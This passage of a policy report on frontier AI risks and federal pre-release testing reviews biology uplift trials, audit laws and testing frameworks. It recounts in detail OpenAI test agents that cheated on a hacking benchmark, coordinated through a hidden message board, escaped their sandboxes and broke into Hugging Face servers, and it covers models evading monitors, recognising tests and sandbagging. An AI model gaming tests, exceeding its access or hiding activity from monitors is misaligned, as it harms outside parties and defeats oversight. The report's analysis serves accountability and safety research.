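The laboratory results are much less clear. In the largest trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resemble the process of making a virus. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. That is about four people against five, far too few to show a difference either way.

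The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and its members tended to get further before failing. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have hindered these novices a little or more than doubled their chances. The trial doesn't prove that the danger is imaginary, nor do the paper-based studies prove that anyone with a chatbot can make a weapon.

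A fairly simple explanation for the gap is that a written plan mostly requires knowledge, which language models have in abundance, while laboratory work also requires manual skill. A beginner also may not notice the mistake that ruined an experiment, and so can't ask the model about it. As with OpenAI's earlier study, neither kind of trial shows much about whether AI helps people get the materials.

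All of these trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and the models of December 2026 are much stronger. Results from volunteers with a few weeks to spare may also be a poor guide to what a determined group with money and some training could do. The International AI Safety Report recounts that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That was a sensible precaution, but failing to rule out a risk is weaker evidence than demonstrating it. The controlled trials also concentrate on biology. AISI tests models on chemistry too, but no public evidence on chemical weapons is as informative as the Active Site trial.

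### Agents acting outside their limits

The best-documented case began in July 2026 with a routine OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. It ran the agents in sandboxes, or isolated virtual computers, to keep them away from the internet and from one another.

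Some of the tasks may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave each other messages in a service that supplied them with software, then used flaws in that service to reach the internet.

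OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them used the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and did not plan to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

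The agents didn't need the attack even to cheat, because they had already worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they searched Hugging Face for clues to how it worked. OpenAI had not built that check into its version of the test. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but they continued anyway.

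The agents did real damage. They ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They went from a foothold on one server to control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from a single weekend.

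| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared software service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
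| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

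OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it understood what had happened, but it took eight days from the start of the break-in to notice a problem and had missed warnings since May. The failure was as much in the organisation as in the software, because the people running the response in early July did not know about the message board, even though another team had seen signs of it.

The outside investigation was valuable but limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work to study, so much text that they relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the later attack on its own systems, and could remove non-public information. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but it admits that in some editing decisions it considered the risk of discouraging other companies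 from inviting investigators in. That worry is understandable for an organisation that depends on invitations, but a government investigator with legal powers would have less reason to share it.

Nothing in the published evidence suggests that the agents had a goal beyond passing the test, and sceptics object to calling them "rogue". *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, as saying that the system had not run amok and had simply cheated at what it was asked to do. OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour. Both points are fair, but Hugging Face's servers were compromised whatever the agents' goal was, and companies will keep testing powerful models with the safeguards off, since this is the only way to learn what the models can do.

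The problem extends beyond any one company and beyond industry. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in one of the institute's cyber tests took sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls and had resumed most of its work by 1 October. Any federal body that tests dangerous capabilities will need to be at least as careful.

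Any estimate of how often agents might do something similar unnoticed is a matter of judgement. METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, before the attack. Its *Progress Report* (2026) uses the term "rogue deployment" for agents that keep working without any person knowing about it. METR thought it plausible that the companies' agents could have begun a small one and might have had a reason to. METR did not report finding one.

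Newer models seem to behave better in tests. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used passwords or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might take a risk that it would avoid if the consequences looked real. The improvement is encouraging, but 3.1% is a poor estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

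Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISSI who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gives the most alarming reading of the Hugging Face attack. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that the attack followed nearly the same course as an attempt by AI systems to seize power would, except that the agents neither aimed to take over nor treated people as obstacles, which are large exceptions. He puts the chance of such a takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, but this is an expert's judgement that no experiment has tested. The case for federal action against break-outs doesn't depend on his estimate, because break-outs have already happened.

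### Models becoming harder to monitor

Companies and testers supervise AI agents partly by having another AI model review the agents' actions. This monitor may also read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Reading the chain of thought is useful only as long as it shows what the agent is doing or planning to do.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models and suggests that monitoring AI systems is becoming less dependable. Newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In another test, researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions, and recent models evaded the monitor more often. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version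 of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind these results, that some properties that monitoring relies on are weakening faster than they expected.

These are test results, and in the sandbox test the researchers told the models to escape, which an ordinary user would rarely do. In May 2026 AISI itself judged that existing oversight methods largely worked well for the systems of that time, but it listed more than 20 ways they could get worse. The December results give some reason to think that some of these are starting to happen, but they don't show that monitoring has stopped working.

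In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI failed mainly because it wasn't watching the tests closely enough and didn't connect the alerts it received. Better use of existing monitoring would probably have stopped the attack. Hidden reasoning was not the main problem, since many of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Agents disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the records METR evaluated, but all the disguises it saw were small.

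The decline in monitorability is therefore more a warning about future incidents than an explanation of past ones. If the next group of agents reveals less in writing, investigators will find it harder to determine what happened and why. There is little reason to wait for that to happen before measuring the problem, especially since measurement is inexpensive and restricts nobody.

### Automation of AI research

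AI now does a good deal of the work of improving AI. The worry is that better models will speed up the research that produces even better ones, until neither the companies nor the government can check them fast enough. People in the field call the extreme version recursive self-improvement.

METR made the most detailed outside study, working with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It had access to test scores of unreleased models, data on computing power and about 15 interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of test scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

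Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI use but stressed that this number is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their own gains, up to 12 times. METR treated those as very weak evidence, because people answered casually and one person working faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

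The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. That is a legitimate commercial reason, but the removal leaves Congress and the public relying on METR's word. The report also says that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

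OpenAI's internal figures show both the progress and its limits. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the share of the company's research tasks that agents completed without help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures imply that the agents had about an even chance of completing internal tasks of roughly two hours, far below the 27 hours in METR's tests. Agents did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work in 26% of research tasks in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised it, according to Inc. Russia's report on a letter that AISI's leaders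 sent to the British prime minister on 30 November. Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the best case for scepticism. He looked at the length of real internal tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. That length was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, 16 minutes at OpenAI. By his calculation, estimates based on test scores overstate it by a factor of 41 at Google and 33 at OpenAI. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but spending also pays for staff, data and experiments, so the two accounts don't directly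 contradict each other.

Naam's figures are good evidence against claims that AI can already work for days without help, but they are weaker evidence about how much it speeds up research. A research team can gain a lot from an assistant that often fails if the failures are easy to spot and the assistant can try again. OpenAI's numbers also roughly doubled or more in seven months. If both observations are right, AI is speeding up research while people still make most of the decisions, which also fits METR's interviews.

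Forecasts of AI progress differ widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance not far below 50%. AISI's leaders told the prime minister that they don't know when or by how much progress will speed up, and that shortages of computing power or data could slow it. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months but said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. A federal body can't responsibly plan around one of these dates, but it can prepare in case the early ones are right. The most useful first step is to find out what is happening inside the companies, because the public evidence is mostly numbers that the companies choose to release.

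### Which of the committee's doubts still hold?

Cyberattacks and agents that break out of tests are no longer "largely speculative" risks. The description still fits an AI takeover and research that speeds up without limit, both of which depend on arguments about systems that don't exist yet. Biological risk falls in between. The debate over marginal risk that the committee noted in 2024 continues, but researchers now have evidence from trials, and the plausible range has narrowed.

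The committee's criticism that the science of testing was underdeveloped has proved more accurate than its judgement of the dangers. Researchers' interpretations of a time horizon still differ by a large factor, models often identify their situation as a possible test, and Anthropic removed the most informative evidence from the main study of research automation.

In the table below, "strong" evidence means documented harm or misconduct affecting real outsiders, "moderate" means measured effects with uncertain real-world consequences, and "weak" means mostly argument.

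| Risk | Strength of evidence | Largest gap | What a federal body could add that companies cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled cyberattack | Strong | How much worse AI makes the attacks | Combine secret intelligence on attackers with reports from victims in every industry |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Moderate for biology, weak for chemistry | Whether current models help novices succeed in a laboratory | Compare models' answers with classified knowledge of real weapons programmes |
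| Agents acting outside their limits | Strong for break-outs, weak for takeover | How often it happens unnoticed | Investigate without needing the company's invitation, if Congress grants the power |
| Models becoming harder to monitor | Moderate | Whether it has yet caused a serious failure | Run the same measurements on every company's models and compare them |
| Automation of AI research | Moderate for faster research, weak for runaway progress | How much of the speed-up comes from AI and whether it will last | Examine confidential data from rival companies side by side |

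## What should a committee recommend on testing?

In pre-release testing, someone other than the developer examines a model before the public can use it. Federal officials have done this since 2024, always with the developer's permission. NAIAC asked that year for rigorous evaluation standards but never described a test. To be useful now, a committee, most likely PCAST, has to start by explaining how a test works and what should happen when a model does badly.

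### How a pre-release test works

A complete test involves access to the model, a set of tasks, comparison with a threshold, a written result and a consequence.

Testers might get access only to the product the public will use, including its refusals, or to a version with the safeguards switched off, which shows what the model could do for someone who got around them. Reading the model's chain of thought also helps. Testing an early version leaves the developer time to fix problems, but that version may differ from the finished product. A later version is closer to what will be released, but by then the launch date is already set. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that US officials had asked companies for models as close to launch-ready as possible.

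The tasks testers set depend on the danger they are testing for. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results of tests that the American and British government testers ran in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They tested it after its launch but before Moonshot let anyone download it. One task was to take over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 succeeded in one of 10 attempts, after the evaluators had given it a way in. In a separate set of 41 tasks, the leading American models produced 20 full exploits, which let an attacker run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 produced none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

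Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. One success in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Even 10 straight failures would be compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 straight failures. A low rate is also little comfort when an attacker can easily try again. If each try is independent, a model that succeeds one time in 10 has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries. NIST guidance argues that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model to analyse their results, which would at least make such uncertainty visible.

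Next the tester compares the results with a threshold, a level of ability that the government has decided calls for action. For hacking, this might be breaking into a simulated company without human help. For biology, it might be novices doing better by a set amount with the model than with the internet alone. The government has to set the threshold before the test, or people will argue about where it should have been once they know the score. A ranking against other models is useful but can't show whether a model is too dangerous to release.

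The written result should identify the model version, the kind of access, the number of attempts, and the tester's confidence. It should then lead to a decision, such as release, release with conditions, or delay. The Kimi K3 evaluators concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Moonshot released the model for download anyway, and neither government had the power to stop it.

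### What does a pass show?

A pass shows that one version of a model did not complete the tester's tasks with particular tools and limited effort. Someone with better tools or more patience might find abilities the test missed, and the developer could later add new ones at little cost through further training. Tests can also overstate a model's abilities, as the Kimi K3 test may have done by leaving the simulated network undefended.

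Test results are harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested, as Mythos 5.2 often appeared to in AISI's evaluations. Such a model might behave better than usual, or hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a particular problem for tests of how a model tends to behave, because good behaviour in a test it recognises is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Tests of ability are less affected, since a model that completes a difficult attack has usually shown that it can.

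Checking the answer isn't always enough, though. OpenAI's agents worked out how to produce the hidden flags in ExploitGym without doing the tasks, so a tester who looked only at the flags would have credited them with skills they hadn't demonstrated. Sayash Kapoor similarly says in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that checking an agent's final flight booking can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Testers therefore have to examine the whole record of what an agent did, which takes much longer than checking an answer.

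Testers can make their tests more realistic, vary them, and monitor the model after release. These measures help, but no current method can guarantee that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in ordinary use. A committee should therefore ask testers to report what they did and found, and should oppose any arrangement that lets a company advertise a pass as a federal certificate of safety.

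### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

In 2023, before the federal government had an institute to test AI, seven leading companies promised in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. The AI Safety Institute opened that November and signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute also published draft guidelines and ran a joint exercise with its British counterpart, according to a NIST list of its work.

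In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI focused on national security and described itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, which Hatheway takes as a sign that it was not an independent evaluator. But it kept testing, and in May 2026 announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which SpaceX now owns. It also agreed to help GSA evaluate AI for USAi, a platform that supplies AI tools to federal agencies.

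The centre's best-known public evaluations were of Chinese models:

| Published | Model | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | Behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the frontier |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, tested jointly with AISI | Completed the simulated attack in one of 10 attempts but produced no full exploits |

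These reports had a commercial as well as a safety purpose. In 2025 CAISI warned that DeepSeek's security shortcomings and censorship might pose risks to developers, consumers and national security. Its May 2026 estimate of an eight-month lag, based on a suite of benchmarks, was welcome news for American companies. Both reports were useful, but the public learned more from them about DeepSeek than about the American models that most Americans use.

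The centre then largely stopped publishing reports. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 9 June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's new AI order. The Commerce Department had already removed a web page about the centre's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Kimi K3 assessment still came out after the reported pause, perhaps partly because it had British co-authors.

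Members of both parties objected. In June Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He also praised the NSA's expertise and asked that the centre and the agency work together. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why the centre could not publish its assessments. Khanna also complained that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship, which the administration had told it to study in the AI Action Plan.

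Leadership has been a problem too. The White House removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. By November the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and an acting director who also ran NIST. The Associated Press reported that the centre was still not publishing research and that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

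### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 shifted main responsibility for testing from Commerce to the security agencies. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the work to the Treasury Secretary, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Commerce, through NIST, is one of several departments they must consult. The text does not mention the testing centre.

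The group had 60 days to produce two things, one of which was a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and setting the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting other officials. Since the process covers only cyber capabilities, a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping people make a virus would not be covered. That is a large gap for PCAST to point out, because biosecurity is one of the three subjects of its report.

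The other was a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who can use it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to those partners, which may be some time before the public launch. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models, and it specifies no consequence for a model that tests badly.

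The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the arrangement could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short. It also noted that a government store of sensitive details about frontier models would attract attackers. Still, a month's access to an unreleased model, with NSA specialists examining it, is more than any federal tester could count on before, provided the companies keep agreeing to it.

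On 4 August the White House presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it. The order calls for a classified benchmarking process but does not require the framework itself to be secret.

The framework is known only from leaks. Nolan reports that it covers state-of-the-art closed models (ones that users can't download) that present national security risks. Nolan also reports that, according to a person familiar with the briefing, neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" had a clear definition. The framework appears to exclude models that anyone can download. During the review, companies are to keep the model in a high-security environment and restrict their own employees' access. Restricting access is promising, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model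 that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### Should the thresholds be public?

There are decent reasons to keep much of this secret. If the test questions leak, developers can train models to answer them, even by accident, and the scores become meaningless. Detailed results might also show how to carry out an attack, identify a weakness that nobody has fixed, or reveal what American intelligence knows about foreign weapons. Companies will be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the government to protect their trade secrets.

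These are reasons to keep the test questions and detailed results secret. They are much weaker reasons to hide which models need review, how long review takes, and what the government can do when it ends. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points to export controls as a precedent. For decades the government has published the encryption strengths and chip speeds that bring a product under the rules, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could therefore tell whether the rules applied to them without learning how the NSA breaks codes.

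De Mooy would also have each review end in one of a fixed list of outcomes, with written reasons and a right of appeal. If the government ran out of time, the developer could release the model. Officials who wanted to restrict it for longer would have to name the law that allowed them to.

Five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration on 3 August for similar information, including how it distinguishes an isolated jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) from a dangerous capability, and whether independent experts could help with the benchmarks. They were reacting partly to the June export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for all users. They argued that unpredictable government decisions push customers towards Chinese models. Their evidence was thin. It was largely a jump in one Chinese company's share price and the fact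 that Hugging Face used a Chinese model during the July attack because American models refused to help. But a hospital or bank has an obvious reason to avoid a supplier that the government might shut off without warning.

Publishing the framework also has unusually wide support. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to release it. They accepted that he might have to withhold parts of it. They argued that a rulebook known only to the largest companies puts smaller developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see it before writing a law.

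Published thresholds have a weakness too, because companies can aim to stay just below them. This is especially true of a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. A common figure is 10^26 operations, while the EU uses 10^25. De Mooy notes that developers can know their compute before training starts, but they can also arrange their work to stay under the threshold, and better algorithms get more ability from the same computation. Compute is therefore a good way to decide which models to examine, but a poor measure of how dangerous they are. On balance, the government should publish the criteria, time limits and possible outcomes, and keep the test questions and sensitive findings secret.

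### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September 2026 takes a different approach and leaves most of the checking to the companies. The people who signed it were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

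1. Technical controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

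This is a sensible way to organise a company. A strong internal team and an attentive board might have connected the warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack. But the outside auditor judges whether the controls work, and a company could have well-run controls around a model that no outsider has tested for dangerous abilities. The 2023 commitments did at least include outside testing of the systems themselves.

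Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies are to develop standards together. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That summary is fair about enforcement, though a little unfair to the third layer.

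The deadlines agreed on 3 December add some pressure, but their order is odd. The companies are to hire auditors by the end of December but need minimum internal standards only by the end of January (CNA, 2026). The auditors could therefore be hired a month before there are standards to judge against, and an audit is worth little until someone has decided what the auditor should look for. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a related criticism of OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, saying that the obligations it lists are really a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites.

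The administration may go further. Scott Kupor, one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that outside auditors could report to boards while officials could still check compliance and pursue enforcement, MeriTalk reported. He added that officials would not just take the companies' word that they had done the work. The Accord says its measures might eventually become law. For now, a company that hired a friendly auditor or ignored a bad report would face no penalty under the Accord.

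### California's rules for auditors

California has started to address who counts as an independent auditor. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) has the text of the first, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has the official summary of the second.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Auditors that want the state to designate them as "independent verification organizations" | Anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit |
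| Compulsory for auditors? | No | Yes, from 2029 |
| Main requirement | Prove expertise in assessing AI risks, and independence | Register with the state and follow professional standards |
| Conflicts of interest | May charge the company a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result | May not audit with an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity |
| Reporting | Annual report to the state on methods and funding | Signed report to the company for each audit |
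| Penalty | Loss of designation | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |

Neither law requires an AI company to hire an auditor. Both define a "covered" audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so whether an audit under the Accord counts depends on which controls it examines. SB 813 does give companies a reason to volunteer, because if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says this wording suggests that courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but that its exact meaning is unclear.

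Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry could not "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Her law has fairly strict rules to prevent this. For example, auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months.

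The weak point is timing, because the six companies will have hired their auditors under the Accord months before California can say who is qualified, even though Newsom has shortened the state's deadlines. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 but gives the state until 2028 to develop its criteria, and AB 1405 allows until 2029 for the registry. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to finish the SB 813 criteria by 1 May 2027 and the registry that same year. (Mondaq gives both May and December for the registry.) A federal committee could save time by recommending that the federal government adopt California's conflict-of-interest rules, which already exist in detail, instead of writing its own.

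### Who should do the testing?

There are three main designs, and each is strong where another is weak.

| | Government testers | Licensed private auditors | Company self-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Depends on companies' consent, but can include classified information | As much as the contract allows | Complete |
| Expertise | Strong on secret threats, but hard to staff | Good at a few organisations | Deepest |
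| Independence | High from companies, lower from politicians | Depends on who pays and who can end the contract | Low |
| Cost | Taxpayers pay | Companies pay, and may pass it on | Companies pay, with little duplication |

AI companies have much more expertise and equipment than the government. According to Hatheway, nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. No federal agency will match this soon, least of all CAISI, which has $10 million a year. Self-testing will therefore remain the largest part of any testing system, and a committee that ignored this would recommend something nobody could carry out.

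Private evaluators can provide some independence, but companies can limit what the evaluators see or stop using them. METR, one of the best, receives free computing credits from the companies whose models it tests. Outside testers also make mistakes. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test that an outside firm, Irregular, had set up incorrectly. A licence should therefore cover secure test environments as well as conflicts of interest.

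Government testers, unlike the other testers, can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of real weapons and attacks. They can also run the same test on every company's models. They have no stake in the companies' profits, but they are not independent of the White House, as the removal of CAISI's director and the halt in publication show.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights group, asked in the Associated Press article what government testing is for if companies are to test themselves and hire outsiders too. A reasonable answer is to divide the work. Companies would test everything at their own expense, licensed auditors would check that the companies' controls work, and the government would test a few dangerous abilities itself and spot-check the rest. Medicine works somewhat like this, with drug companies running clinical trials under a framework set by the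 Food and Drug Administration. But drug regulators can refuse approval, and no one in the federal government has that power over AI models in general.

### A model recommendation

A committee could put this into a recommendation specific enough for an official to accept or reject:

> The President should direct the Secretary of Commerce, through CAISSI and with the NSA's help on classified matters, to offer to test every new American frontier model before release for cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, and agents acting outside their limits. A model should qualify if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, or if the developer's own tests show that it equals or exceeds a model that has already qualified. A major upgrade should count as a new model. CAISSI should publish these criteria and review them every six months. It should finish each test within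 30 days of receiving working access, after which the developer may release the model unless an official restricts it in writing under a named law. Within 14 days of release, CAISSI should publish the version it tested, the access it had, the risks it examined and its conclusions, leaving out test questions, unrepaired weaknesses and trade secrets. It should also name any developer that declined the test. Federal agencies should not buy a qualifying model if its developer declined the test or has not fixed a serious problem that CAISSI found.

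CAISSI is a better choice than the NSA to lead because it has agreements with five major developers, has tested for more than cyber risks, and can publish its work without declassifying it. But it is small and has no permanent director, so the recommendation would achieve little without funding and a stable appointment. Trump would have to supplement Order 14409, which gives the NSA the decision about covered models, but he could do that without Congress.

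Thirty days is enough for automated tests and for experts to attack a model, but far too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's. CAISSI's conclusions about biology would therefore depend mostly on written and computer-based tasks, which seem to overstate how much a model helps in the laboratory, and CAISSI should acknowledge this in its reports. If a model can be released when time runs out, an overworked tester could let a dangerous one through by default. But if release had to wait for officials to act, they could delay a model indefinitely by doing nothing, which would amount to the licence that the order rules out.

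The purchasing rule is probably the most a president could impose without a new law, and it could start from CAISSI's agreement with GSA. It would matter more to a company that sells heavily to the government than to one with mostly private customers, which might respond more to the prospect of CAISSI publicly naming it as the one developer that refused. Neither measure would affect a Chinese company that releases its model for anyone to download, as Moonshot did, so CAISSI would have to keep testing such models after their release and warn American users about what it finds.

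## What should AI companies have to report?

Pre-release testing might not have covered the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't plan to release it. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that the most serious risks often appear only after people start using a system, when private companies hold most of the information about what goes wrong.

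The government can get that information in three ways. It can require developers to tell it about a powerful model before release. It can require incident reports, which notify an authority that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. And it can protect employees who report concerns, so that officials hear about problems even when a company doesn't disclose them. As of December 2026, no federal law specifically imposes any of these duties on frontier developers. California law does, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

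### The committee's proposals of 2023

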